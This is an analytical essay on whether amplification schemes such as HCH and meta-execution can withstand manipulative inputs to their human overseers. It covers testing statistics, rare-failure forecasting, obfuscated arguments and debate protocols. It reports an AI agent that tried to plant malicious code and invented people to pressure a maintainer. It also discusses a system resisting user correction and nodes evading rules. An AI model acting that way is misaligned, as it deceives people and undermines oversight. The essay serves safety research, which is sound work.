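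These results suggest that written commands alone have little power, and that much of the obedience came from having a trusted person in the room and a task that seemed worthwhile. A message that appealed to the importance of the research might work better than one that gave orders. But a fifth of participants still obeyed orders given by telephone, and the exemplar might be someone who would have done the same.

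Conversion to a cult comes closest to a lasting change of goals. In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church, which critics accused of brainwashing its recruits. Of about 1,000 people who attended its residential workshops in the London area in 1979, around 90% had no further involvement. About 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later. Most didn't join even though they had already agreed to attend and spent days with friendly believers, away from anyone who might disagree. The few who did might have joined every time under the same conditions, and the figures don't show how many of them would have changed their lives after reading one page.

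AI systems have tried social engineering on real people without anyone asking them to. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave an AI agent a security challenge. The agent had internet access, and some of its safety filters were turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the person who had warned the maintainer began to doubt himself when two accounts disagreed with him. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed he was right.

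The agent was trying to solve its challenge, not searching for the most persuasive possible message, so its failure puts no limit on what such a search would find. AISI also warns that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome. A node could use the same defence against a false claim about code, but it would have no similar test for a claim about what it ought to value. It would also have better reason to give way if the two accounts that disagreed with it belonged to copies of itself.

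### Inputs optimized by machine

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, came closer to an automated search for human weaknesses. They trained a neural network to imitate how people behaved in a simple task, trained a second system to steer the imitation, and then used the second system on new people. An attacker with a model of the exemplar could follow the same steps.

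In one task, people repeatedly chose between two options that sometimes paid a reward. Before each choice, the system decided whether each option would pay, and it had to assign both options the same number of rewards over the session. It still got people to choose the target option about 70% of the time. It rewarded that option until people favoured it, then assigned the other option's rewards to rounds when people were unlikely to choose that one. In another task, people had to press a button for one symbol and not press it for another. The system caused about a quarter more mistakes by reordering the symbols.

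The people in these experiments kept trying to do well, and the system exploited their sensible ways of learning from what they saw. It also needed them to make a long series of choices so that it could adjust after each one. A single question to a node doesn't allow this kind of adjustment, though a node who exchanges hundreds of messages with a trained assistant would be in a similar position to the participants.

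Changes to images can influence people in a way that is harder to notice. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered pictures to fool a group of image-recognition networks, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. The changes made people somewhat more likely to give the wrong answer, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) let people look at pairs of altered pictures for as long as they liked and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the picture altered in that direction slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255.

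Changes designed to fool machines partly carried over to people, so neither team had to search for human weaknesses directly. That makes it more plausible that an attack on a model of the exemplar would affect the real person. But the effects were small shifts in close judgements, and changes are harder to hide in text. A pixel can be darkened imperceptibly, but a reader can see a replaced letter or word. A search could still choose among wordings that all look natural, as the approval-trained models did, but the reader would then be responding to the meaning of the words.

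Photosensitive epilepsy shows that an input can overwhelm a person without persuading them of anything. In December 1997, a few seconds of rapidly alternating red and blue light in a *Pokémon* cartoon sent about 685 of its millions of viewers in Japan to hospital. Roughly one person in 4,000 has this kind of epilepsy, and intelligence and determination don't help them resist a seizure. In a much rarer condition, reading can set off seizures, though the trigger is usually the act of reading rather than what the text says.

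A seizure stops someone from working but doesn't give them a new goal to pursue competently. A developer could also screen the exemplar for these conditions, since doctors know what triggers them and can test for photosensitivity in a few minutes. But nobody could screen for a sentence that has the same effect on only one person without some idea of what the sentence might be.

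## How many harmful questions are there, and could testing find them?

A developer who can't guess what a harmful sentence would say can still try to estimate how long a random search would take to find one. Christiano has proposed a way to measure this, roughly guessed the answer and sketched a plan for testing it. His guess covers only attacks, the messages that make someone stop cooperating. Questions that mislead a cooperative person are probably much more common. If one question in 10,000 misled the exemplar, a random sample of 100 million would contain about 10,000 misleading questions.

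### Measuring how hard a question is to reach

Christiano imagines that someone asks him to choose a question at random. He would use a mixture of methods, none of them malicious. Sometimes he might type random characters, ask about an event in his life, or sort all possible questions into categories and flip a coin at each fork. About half the time, he would think of a random question, start answering it, and pick one of the subquestions that came up. Together, these methods give each question Q some probability, µ(Q), of coming up. Its complexity is

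k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. A question that comes up once in 1,000 random draws has a complexity of about 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a million has about 20. Selection pressure is measured in the same bits, because someone would have to look through about a million random questions to find the 20-bit question.

A question's complexity in this sense depends on how likely someone is to ask it, not on its length or difficulty. "Is there life on other planets?" is hard to answer, but people often ask it, so its complexity is low. A string of twenty random letters is far more complex. If Christiano typed twenty random lower-case letters 5% of the time, any particular string would have a probability of 0.05/26²⁰, or a complexity of about 98 bits.

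He also defines complexity for a whole process of choosing questions. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the process raises any question's probability, compared with the random source. Picking the best of n random candidates can make a question at most n times as likely, so it adds at most log₂ n bits of complexity.

This second definition works better when there are many attacks. Suppose a persuasive argument can be worded in 10²⁰ ways, each with a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Each wording has a complexity of about 100 bits, but their combined probability is 10⁻¹⁰, so a random search would need only about 10¹⁰ draws, or 33 bits, to find one. Christiano treats the complexity of the simplest attack as equivalent to the number of draws needed to find an attack, but the two can be very different when attacks come in many versions. The number of draws matters more for a tree, since any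 version would harm it.

Christiano was sure that his definition wasn't the right one and expected somebody to improve on it. The measure µ depends on who is choosing, and nobody can calculate it for a real question. It is still useful for comparing a test with the tree it is supposed to represent.

### Christiano's two guesses

Christiano bases his guesses on a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who knows about every danger anyone has thought of. He feels fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions contain no attack on such a person, and fairly unsafe assuming this for numbers like 10³⁰. He isn't sure where attacks would start to appear between those two numbers, which are equivalent to about 27 and 100 bits.

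These are intuitions, and they differ enormously. A tree with ten subquestions per node and ten levels below the root contains roughly 10¹⁰ questions. If one random question in 10⁹ is an attack, and the tree's questions resemble random ones, the tree will contain about ten attacks. If the rate is one in 10²⁰, the chance that it contains any is about one in ten billion. Both rates are within Christiano's range.

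### How many words is that?

William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, treated the two numbers as possible sizes for the fixed set of messages a node may read, and calculated how long each message could be. With 10⁸ possible messages, each could be an image of 6 greyscale pixels, a string of 5 letters, or 2 words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000. The word limit is 2 because two such choices give 10,000 × 10,000, or 10⁸, combinations. With 10³⁰ messages, the limits would be about 24 pixels, 20 letters or 7 words.

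Saunders's other conversion, 10 to 38 words of typical English, is more doubtful. Ordinary prose is partly predictable, so each word carries fewer bits than a freely chosen word would, but his figures imply only 2.6 bits per word. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018) reports higher values for a large collection of English text, 4.55 bits per word from a language model and 3.46 from a statistical estimate based on short runs of words. It also cites an early estimate by Shannon of 11.82 bits per word. Dividing Shannon's figure by an average word length of 4.5 letters gives 2.6 bits per letter. Saunders may therefore have applied a per-letter figure to words, though the match could be a coincidence.

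The earlier estimate of about 1 bit per character also suggests shorter limits. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) settles on the same figure after reviewing estimates from 0.6 to 1.3, and *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) finds that a modern language model gives a consistent result. At 1 bit per character, Christiano's range is 27 to 100 characters, or about 5 to 18 words. Udell's 280-character messages are far longer than the length at which Christiano feels unsafe.

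| How the words are chosen | Bits per word | Words at 10⁸ | Words at 10³⁰ | Bits in six words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical English, Saunders's implied figure | 2.6 | 10 | 38 | 16 |
| Typical English, statistical estimate | 3.46 | 8 | 29 | 21 |
| Typical English, language model | 4.55 | 6 | 22 | 27 |
| Freely, from 875 words | 9.8 | 3 | 10 | 59 |
| Freely, from 10,000 words | 13.3 | 2 | 7 | 80 |

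The 875-word vocabulary comes from Simplified Technical English, a restricted language for maintenance manuals, which *Rip van Winkle's Razor* uses as another way to count bits.

Udell says Christiano thinks inputs are guaranteed to be safe only up to about the length of a sentence with six common words, and Udell agrees. But Christiano's guess was about a number of questions, and a six-word limit matches that number only if the sentences are as predictable as ordinary prose. Ordinary prose carries 4.55 bits per word, so six words come to 27 bits, almost exactly the limit of 10⁸ questions. A six-word limit would also let unusual sentences through, however. Choosing six words freely from a list of 875 allows about 4 × 10¹⁷ messages, and choosing them from a vocabulary of 10,000 allows 10²⁴. Both numbers are well inside the range where Christiano isn't sure. To stay within 10⁸, a tree would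 need a list of permitted messages as well as a word limit.

Udell also asks readers to recall the shortest argument that ever changed their mind about values. For most people, it was probably longer than six words. But a message can make people stop work without changing their values. "Your daughter is in intensive care" has six words, and most parents who believed it would stop whatever they were doing. A developer could prepare the exemplar for that message, but it would be harder to prepare it for every short message that depends on something the exemplar cares about.

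### Testing 100 million questions by hand

Christiano thinks it would be easy to check whether 100 million random questions contain an attack. He estimates that one person producing a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year. At that rate, 100 million questions would take one person 500 years, or a team of ten 50 years.

He expects to do much better by looking for attacks deliberately. He suspects that even a little selection would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, which would cut the work to between six months and 50 years for one person. Testers could also generate many questions at once and try only the suspicious ones. He would be surprised if testers found an attack on a careful overseer, but if they did, he thinks developers could probably strengthen the overseer against it.

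The reduction in testing depends on a guess about how good testers are at finding attacks. A test of 100,000 deliberately chosen questions that produces no failure is as informative as one of 10⁸ random questions only if the testers are 1,000 times better than chance. They might be that good at finding manipulative arguments, which people know how to write, but no better than chance at finding a kind of attack that nobody has imagined.

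Thirty seconds is also too short for some questions to harm an overseer, since an argument that takes an hour to understand can't convert anyone in that time. At 15 minutes each, the shortest time Saunders gives for a node that can read freely, 10⁸ tests would take 15,000 person-years. At a working day each, they would take about 400,000 person-years.

The exemplar could test only a small fraction of the questions, since even 200,000 a year for forty years would cover just 8 million. Other testers would have to do the rest, and they might not share the exemplar's weaknesses. The exemplar would also remember earlier questions, whereas each node in HCH starts fresh. After a thousand manipulative arguments, the exemplar may be more suspicious than the nodes would be.

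Somebody also has to notice when a test finds a harmful question, and a misled or hijacked tester may not report it. So the tests need either questions with known answers or an observer who hasn't read the message.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the testers finish all 10⁸ random questions and find no attack. If a share p of questions are attacks, a clean result has probability (1 − p)^n, where n is the number of tests. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

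p ≈ 3/n = 3 × 10⁻⁸

The true rate may be much lower, or zero. For the tree of 1,111,111 nodes discussed earlier, this result would be reassuring because it limits the chance of any attack to about 3%. But a tree that has 10¹⁰ questions could still contain 300 attacks.

More generally, a random test that finds no attacks must include about three times as many questions as the tree to show that the expected number of attacks in the tree is below one. Testers would need 3 × 10¹² questions to show that a tree of 10¹⁰ questions has at most a 1% chance of containing an attack. At Christiano's pace, that would take 15 million person-years.

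All of this assumes that the testers recognise every failure. If they recognised only 30%, about the share of planted errors that the BMJ's reviewers found, a test of 10⁸ questions with no recognised failures would still be compatible with a rate as high as 10⁻⁷, and the large tree could contain up to 1,000 attacks.

The result also applies only to questions that come from the same source as the test questions, and selecting among candidates can weaken it quickly. If every node picks the best of 1,000 random candidates, an attack can become up to 1,000 times as likely, so the limit rises from 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. With the best of 33 million candidates, or about 25 bits of selection on Christiano's measure, the limit reaches 100% and the test no longer rules out anything. The program that tried a billion wordings of a summary would be past that point. These are worst cases, since selection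 for accuracy or brevity may not favour attacks at all.

Running a small tree and testing its questions would give a more realistic sample, but it would underrepresent patterns that build up with depth. In the earlier example of a framing that spreads through the tree, the framing would appear in at most 26% of nodes in a trial tree with two levels below the root, well below its share at deeper levels.

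ARC, an AI alignment research organisation, has an even stricter rule, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, even if a model has done well on 100 random inputs. Ordinary statistics allows that inference when new inputs come from the same source. ARC wants estimates that don't depend on it, and calls the methods that would produce them "mechanistic", though it admits that it has no clear definition of the word. Nobody knows how to produce such an estimate for a human brain.

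### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A clean test gives such a weak guarantee partly because it records only whether each question caused a failure, not how close it came to causing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used near misses to predict how a language model would behave across far more questions than they had tested.

The method starts by measuring each question's elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives a bad answer to it. A model that almost always refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in 10,000 attempts. Researchers can estimate this probability by sampling many answers to the same question. For one specific answer, they can often calculate it directly from the model's output probabilities.

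They then rank the questions by this chance and look at how it grows towards the top of the ranking. If p is the elicitation probability that only one question in n exceeds, Jones and colleagues convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

For large n, they expect ψ to rise in a straight line as log n increases. This comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate things like the worst flood in a century. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

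Here is a made-up example with a line through only two points. For each tenfold increase in n, −log p shrinks by a third.

| Share of questions at least this risky | Chance of a bad answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | 6.5% | Forecast |

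A tester who asked each of 1,000 such questions once would almost certainly see no bad answers and might conclude that the model was safe. According to the forecast, the worst of a million questions would cause a bad answer about one time in fifteen.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and on whether models would choose actions such as seeking power. When they used 900 misuse questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all forecasts of the worst misuse question, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is.

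They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single question is very risky. Unlike an average failure rate, a list of elicitation probabilities can therefore distinguish random lapses from shared failures.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines a more efficient way to estimate each question's risk with a similar forecast of the chance that at least one of n new questions will exceed a chosen level of risk. The same calculation gives the chance of a failure somewhere in a tree.

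Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, so their results would support an estimate for a million questions from a test of 1,000, but not for 10¹⁰. The line is fitted to only ten scores, so an unusual test sample can skew it. The method also assumes that the test questions and the later ones come from the same source. Testers could instead search for failures deliberately, but Jones and colleagues note that they might find failures too rare to matter, or look in the wrong place and miss the ones that do.

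### Could the same method work on people?

A person can't give 500 fresh answers to the same question, because they remember their earlier attempts. Asking 500 different people once each would show how people vary, but not how often one exemplar would fail. A trained model of the exemplar would answer afresh each time, but the forecast would then apply to the model rather than the exemplar.

Researchers could partly replace repeated sampling by grading each reaction, for example by measuring how far the exemplar's view shifts on a 100-point scale. They could then use the largest shifts to forecast how far the most persuasive text in a million might move the exemplar. If each test took 14 minutes, like the conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, 1,000 tests would take one person about six weeks of full-time work. That is realistic for somebody whose judgement a developer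 plans to copy millions of times, though the exemplar might become more wary or more tired during the tests.

The forecast would be reliable only if the worst failures were stronger versions of the milder ones. That is plausible for ordinary persuasion, where an argument that moves someone 15 points probably works much like one that moves them 30. It is less plausible for a threat against the exemplar's family, or for the strange strings of characters that Udell imagines. Suppose 999,999 texts in a million move the exemplar by less than 20 points, and the remaining one moves them by 100. A test of 1,000 texts would probably miss that one, and the line through the test's ten largest shifts would not predict it.

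## Does breaking questions into small pieces protect the people who answer them?

Even testing 100 million questions without finding a failure gives little reassurance about a tree whose nodes may read anything. Christiano mainly proposes restricting what they read. If nodes see only short, common questions, testers can try a large share of what a node will ever see, and nobody reads a long or unusual message in full. The goal is security amplification, which means making a group harder to attack than any of its members.

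### The argument for splitting

Christiano measures a question's complexity in bits, by how rarely it would come up in a random draw. His argument then has three premises:

1. A group can answer any question above some level of complexity, k₀, by splitting it into strictly simpler questions.
2. No question at or below k₀ is an attack on a single person.
3. A group behaves well as long as each of its members does.

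If all three are true, an attacker gains nothing by sending the group a complex message, because each person reads only a piece too simple to harm them. The simplest attack on the group is then more complex than the simplest attack on one person. A group made of such groups should be even harder to attack, and Christiano hopes to repeat this grouping until nobody could feasibly find an attack.

Each round has to multiply the difficulty of an attack, because adding a fixed amount would be far too slow. Suppose an attacker must search a billion messages to find one that works on a single person. If each round doubles that number, fifty rounds raise it to about 10²⁴. If each round adds another billion, fifty rounds raise it to only 51 billion. The exemplar also has to be fairly secure at the start, just as voting needs an exemplar that is already fairly reliable. If random questions often make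 the exemplar fail, splitting questions into smaller pieces won't reach a safe level.

In an ordinary amplification tree, a node reads the whole question before splitting it, so splitting doesn't protect that node if the question is an attack.

### How meta-execution handles one sentence

Meta-execution is Christiano's way around this. Nodes exchange messages made of text and pointers, where a pointer refers to something the reader hasn't seen. Suppose a group has to decide whether the sentence "Hugh is not playing solitaire" is true. Part of the work might go like this:

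| What a node sees | What the node does |
|---|---|
| Is [s] true? | Asks another node what [s] asserts |
| What does [s] assert? It is a list of five words. | Creates five copies and lets each read one word |
| "solitaire" | Answers questions about the word, such as whether it names a game |
| [a] is a name, [b] is an activity, and a third word negates the link between them. | Replies that [s] asserts that [a] is not doing [b] |
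| Is it true that [a] is not doing [b]? | Asks whether [a] is doing [b], and reverses the answer |

The group works out what the sentence means without anybody reading it. Someone still has to find out what Hugh is doing, but nodes who each see very little can do that too.

When a parent questions a copy, the system keeps the original copy unchanged and creates a second one that remembers the exchange, so a parent who gets a strange answer can return to the earlier version. Each node has a budget of operations and must give part of it to any node it consults. The system also reads out the final answer through small questions, such as "What is the first character?", which it can reduce to yes-or-no questions.

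Saunders calls a person who may read any text a high-bandwidth overseer. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only inputs, including replies from other nodes, that belong to a small, fixed set, and passes everything else along unread. Saunders originally pictured amplification with high-bandwidth overseers, but concluded that Christiano's approach was meant to use low-bandwidth ones. He warns against confusing the two. Christiano's confidence is mostly in a method that doesn't give overseers a day to read, although it's easy to imagine a sensible person doing good work with that time.

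### Why a subquestion can be simpler than its parent

Splitting a question helps only if the pieces are simpler. Christiano expects them to be, because many different questions lead to the same subquestion. For example, "When did [a] happen?" could come up when someone asks whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression, or whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu.

Half the time, his random source returns a subquestion of some other random question. If each question has N subquestions, and Q₁, Q₂ and so on are the questions that lead to subquestion Q′, then the probability µ of drawing Q′ is at least

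µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

With 16 subquestions per question, 2N is 32, or 2⁵. If 32 equally likely questions lead to Q′, the formula guarantees only that Q′ is no more complex than they are. Even for that guarantee, each subquestion has to leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent, so someone who sees only the subquestion should have less than a 1-in-32 chance of guessing the parent.

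Suppose a parent question has a complexity of 60 bits and 1,024 equally likely questions lead to the same subquestion. The subquestion then has a complexity of at most 55 bits. If every level reduced complexity by five bits, seven levels would bring a 60-bit question below 27 bits, roughly the complexity at which Christiano feels fairly safe.

This protection can fail for the questions that matter most. If a node passes on a manipulative argument nearly word for word and asks whether it is valid, anyone can guess the parent question from the subquestion, and the formula guarantees no reduction. The result depends on nodes replacing details with pointers even when the details seem important.

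### Christiano's three test cases

To see whether meta-execution might work, Christiano considers three weaknesses a person could have. He doesn't claim to prove that it would protect against any of them.

In the first case, a person doesn't know that he fails whenever he reads or thinks of the phrase "not playing solitaire". Showing him one letter at a time wouldn't help, because he might guess the rest. With meta-execution, nobody receives the three words together, but nodes also write messages, and a node might happen to write the phrase. Christiano suggests that nodes vary their wording at random. An attacker would then have to make nodes likely to write the phrase themselves, which should be much harder than sending it. Voting could remove the occasional accident. These defenses wouldn't help if the harmful phrase were a very common one, such as "one more".

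Christiano argues that people can parse a thousand-word message one word at a time without anyone facing an impractical amount of work at once. One round can split the message into sentences, and a later round can split the sentences into words.

Handling words carefully doesn't help against an argument that is more convincing than it should be, because somebody eventually has to judge it. A node could avoid relying on an overall impression by asking "Does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" for each step. Another node could then judge whether the record of those steps justifies the conclusion. If the record is convincing but the argument is wrong, either a single step was misleading, in which case the group can split it further, or the person judging the record made a mistake.

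An argument might pass every such check. It would convince the reader, the record of the reader's judgment would convince whoever reviewed it, and the record of that review would be convincing too. Christiano calls such an argument a fixed point. If one exists, attacking the group is never harder than finding that argument, no matter how many rounds are added. He has trouble thinking of a plausible example, and suspects that an argument that survived so much scrutiny might be convincing for good reasons.

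Ordinary reasoning errors are a mild example, at least for misleading questions. If a node assumes that an alarm is right 99% of the time because it detects 99% of intrusions, the record contains a true premise and a simple inference. A copy who makes the same mistake will approve the record, and another copy will approve that review.

Christiano's last case is an intuition that a person can't explain or break into parts. The question might take twenty seconds to answer, and the answer simply feels right. He suggests varying the details of the question, treating the reaction as one piece of evidence, examining an abstract description of the question for reasons to distrust the intuition, and comparing reactions to many similar questions. If the intuition passes all these tests, he isn't sure it should be called a weakness. But a prejudice that affected every version of the question equally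 would also pass them.

### Can the group go wrong when nobody in it does?

The third premise is that well-behaved members make a well-behaved group. Yudkowsky doubted this in a discussion published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He compared the group to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules that let the room as a whole converse in it. The man can't use the room to order the food he likes, because he doesn't understand the conversation. Likewise, small agents who don't understand what they collectively compute can't pass their good intentions on to that computation.

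Another critic argued that meta-execution closely resembles a programming language, so a group could in principle run any program. An attacker might send a message that contains a program in disguise. Each node would receive only harmless questions and honestly carry out one small step, such as comparing two items or following a pointer, but together the nodes would run the attacker's program. Hackers do something similar when they take control of software by chaining together fragments of its own legitimate code.

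Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that misalignment has to come from some specific optimization. This narrows the problem, but a node could still easily start such optimization by accident. In one of Christiano's own examples, a node asks "What does the user want?", gets a description of the user's values, and then asks "What behaviour is best according to those values?" The description is bound to be slightly wrong, and the behaviour that scores highest on it could include stopping the user from correcting the mistake.

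In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano recommended asking "Given my best guess about the user's values, what should I do?" This wording leaves room to check with the user. He also advised against asking for the fastest way to make someone toast without also asking for the drawbacks. He accepted that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned", and hoped that some stronger condition on the members would carry over to the group. He has also said that the people at the nodes would need to understand which kinds of optimization are dangerous, and that he expects this to go well only because he expects theoretical progress.

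So a tree can give harmful answers even when every node is safe, and its designers would need rules for dividing work as well as limits on what people read. The critic conceded that malicious programs might be hard to find or might rarely work. But he added, with help from Saunders, that showing each person only a small piece could make such programs harder for the group to notice.

### What a small view hides

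Charlotte Cowles handed $50,000 to scammers. If meta-execution had split up the callers' instructions, the person at one node might have decided whether someone can withdraw money from her own account, another whether a shoebox can hold it, and another whether government officers sometimes collect evidence. Each could correctly have said yes. Someone who read the whole conversation would be more likely to recognise a scam, though Cowles heard all of it and did not. A person at one node could ask whether the whole message resembles a scam, but they would have to think of the question, and people at other nodes would have to answer it from summaries.

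Ought's experiment on film reviews is the closest thing to a test with people. The judges, who saw one step of an argument at a time, went wrong mostly by overlooking missing evidence. For the political film, the rest of the review would have shown them that the reviewer cared about the film's art, but they saw only the quotations the experts had chosen.

Splitting may not have caused all of these errors, since the gap in the argument was sometimes visible in the step the judges saw. Ought's trees were shallow and its pieces were much larger than those in meta-execution, where a node may see a single word, so the results don't show how well deeper trees with smaller pieces would do. They do suggest that small pieces can protect people from a text that would upset or convert them, while making them easier to mislead by omission.

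Christiano proposed two more direct tests. In the first, people would judge arguments through meta-execution, to see whether they do at least as well as people who read the arguments normally. In the second, researchers would pick a simple idea and see whether people can make good decisions without any of them encountering it, even when an adversary writes the inputs. Christiano also spent part of a summer trying meta-execution in a programming project. This made him more optimistic about his claims, though he remained unsure whether meta-execution was a practical way to automate programming.

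### Skills that people can't split up

Some abilities don't divide into steps. A bilingual person can translate a French sentence well without being able to explain how, but much of that ability is lost if no one may read the whole sentence. Christiano accepts this loss, and says that after enough rounds the system might not know French at all and might only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary.

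Limiting what a node may read also changes what the person contributes. If the set of permitted inputs is small enough, a table of recorded responses could replace the person. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts a huge number of table lookups could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it. Much of amplification's appeal was that AI would learn to reason as people do, with their common sense. With low-bandwidth overseers, people first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI learns that explicit reasoning instead.

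*Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, extends the translation problem to the good intentions that amplification relies on. To help someone, a person has to work out what a request means, notice when it is ambiguous and judge what the other person would object to. People can do much of this only when they see the request in context. If a request to make some money were broken into pieces, the system might hack into a bank because no one answering the pieces knew that the user would object.

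Christiano replied that this would be a lack of competence, and that the system could still be honestly trying to help and open to correction. He expected the problem to be fairly easy to avoid. He hoped that a system that starts with few skills could learn the rest from outside sources, such as books and human experts. Dai answered that the same problem would arise with outside experts. Long questions may corrupt an expert, and the system may then learn from the corrupted answers, but short questions won't teach it everything it needs.

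One commenter in the discussion described a trade-off in how much each person sees. A person who sees a lot may be competent but open to corruption, while one who sees very little may be safe but unable to do the work. The commenter wasn't sure that any amount in between would keep people both safe enough and competent enough.

There is a little evidence that splitting can recover a skill that seems indivisible. In a game inspired by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, two debaters disagree about what is shown in a picture the judge can't see. One might say it shows a cat because the ears are pointed, then defend this by describing the lines that form an ear. If they keep disagreeing, they eventually reach a claim about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano played three rounds and thought the honest debater could win quite easily. But three friendly rounds are a small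 test, and the debaters could see the whole picture.

In a later essay, *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asks more generally whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but is fundamentally beyond human understanding. He looks for a definition of a system that is better informed than any particular simpler computation. He believes the alignment of amplification largely depends on whether HCH has that property.

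He had called meta-execution a plausible approach to security amplification in 2016. In a note he added later, he wrote that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution clearly couldn't work on its own. He didn't give a reason. One likely reason is the loss of tacit skill, since he has said elsewhere that some human abilities can't be broken into pieces. Another is accidental optimization.

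### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Splitting up an argument can fail at its purpose, which is to expose a bad step. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described one such failure, which they called the problem of obfuscated arguments. They had been studying debate, in which one side makes an argument and the other points to the weakest step for a judge to examine. A dishonest debater can make an argument with so many plausible steps that the honest opponent, despite knowing it is wrong, can't say where the error is.

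For example, a quick calculation can show that a large number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose a debater claims that such a number is prime. The debater divides the possible values of its smaller factor into a million ranges and, in a separate step for each range, claims that it contains no factor. If the number is the product of two large primes, exactly one step is false. Each range is too large to search, so the opponent doesn't know which step to challenge.

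This argument can get through an amplification tree even if no node is gullible. A node who receives one range can reasonably say that the step is 99.9999% likely to be true. A parent who treats a million such answers as yes will accept the conclusion. A more careful parent would multiply the probabilities and get about 37%, but a sound argument with a million equally plausible steps would get the same score. The parent therefore can't use the score to reject the false conclusions without also rejecting true ones.

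Training that rewards convincing arguments could produce one whose flaw even the model that wrote it can't locate.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a solution. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims. A second system, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks one estimate to challenge as too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach a claim that a person can judge. The estimator only has to give estimates that the prover can't show to be wrong, and doesn't have to find the flaw itself.

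In the example, the estimator might give each range a 99.9995% chance of containing no factor. Multiplying a million such estimates gives the number less than a 1% chance of being prime. To win, the prover would have to show that one estimate was wrong, which it can't do without much more information about where the factor is.

But an honest prover who correctly claimed that a number was prime would have the same difficulty, because each estimate would be off by only five in a million. The guarantee therefore assumes that true claims have stable arguments, in which small errors in the estimates don't add up to a large change in the conclusion. Mathematicians know much shorter proofs that a number is prime, which an honest prover could use instead. Nobody knows how often stable arguments exist for claims about economics, engineering or what a person ought to value.

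The proof also assumes that the prover doesn't have far more computing power than the estimator, and that training finds good strategies for both. If these assumptions hold, an honest system can win without doing far more computation than its opponent. The person still has to judge the small final claim correctly, so the protocol wouldn't protect a tree from a short question that reliably misleads its exemplar.

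## What other safeguards are there, and what do they cost?

Udell proposes limiting what nodes read, setting rules about what they may do, and checking their work, all together. He concludes that this patchwork would make harmful questions manageable, though the tree would become slower and less useful. One commenter thought he was overselling the approach and playing down its difficulties.

### Rules and refusals

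In Udell's scheme, the exemplar follows a rulebook while producing the answers that the tree copies. The rulebook might forbid open-ended computer searches and require the exemplar to reply "unable to safely answer this question" to any question about politics or decision theory.

Rules like these mainly protect nodes from being hijacked. They do little for a node who is working out how likely an alarm is to be real, because that question doesn't look dangerous. Udell accepts that the rulebook's writers can't foresee every harmful question, but argues that they can rule out large areas of questioning, including many questions they never thought of.

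Broad rules also prevent useful work. A ban on open-ended searches might have kept Udell's theorem prover from returning its threat, but it would also stop safety researchers from using such searches to look for bad consequences of their plans.

A rulebook also restricts nodes' behaviour without changing their goals. The reader who proposed the "42" example pointed out that a node forbidden to give that answer would probably try to convey it in some permitted way. A node also usually has to read a question before recognising that the rules cover it, which may be too late if the question contains a threat.

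A parent can see a refusal and try another approach, whereas it may not notice a bad answer that looks normal. But refusals can still spread up the tree, and the earlier formula for spreading errors also applies to them. Suppose nodes refuse 1% of questions, each node asks ten subquestions, and one refusal in five forces the parent to refuse as well. With six levels below the root, the root refuses about 57% of the time. If parents can work around all but one refusal in twenty, the root refuses about 2% of the time.

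### Subjects the tree couldn't help with

The commenter who thought Udell was overselling the patchwork asked whether people would have to give up on a tree helping with moral and social progress, since that is inescapably political. A tree that speeds up science but refuses political questions could increase people's power faster than their wisdom. The commenter also asked about decision-theoretic problems that people can't avoid, such as how to deal with a rival or a potential partner. Whoever ran the tree would have to solve these without its help.

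Udell agreed about politics. He thinks people reason hopelessly badly about it, so the tree should stick to research that people are good at and help build a second, more powerful AI system, which could help with politics later.

He was more worried about decision theory, because researchers may need a good deal of it to finish making AI safe. He hoped the tree could avoid the most dangerous parts, as some careful people have done while still making progress on it. He admitted that this answer was inadequate and that the problem needed a separate project.

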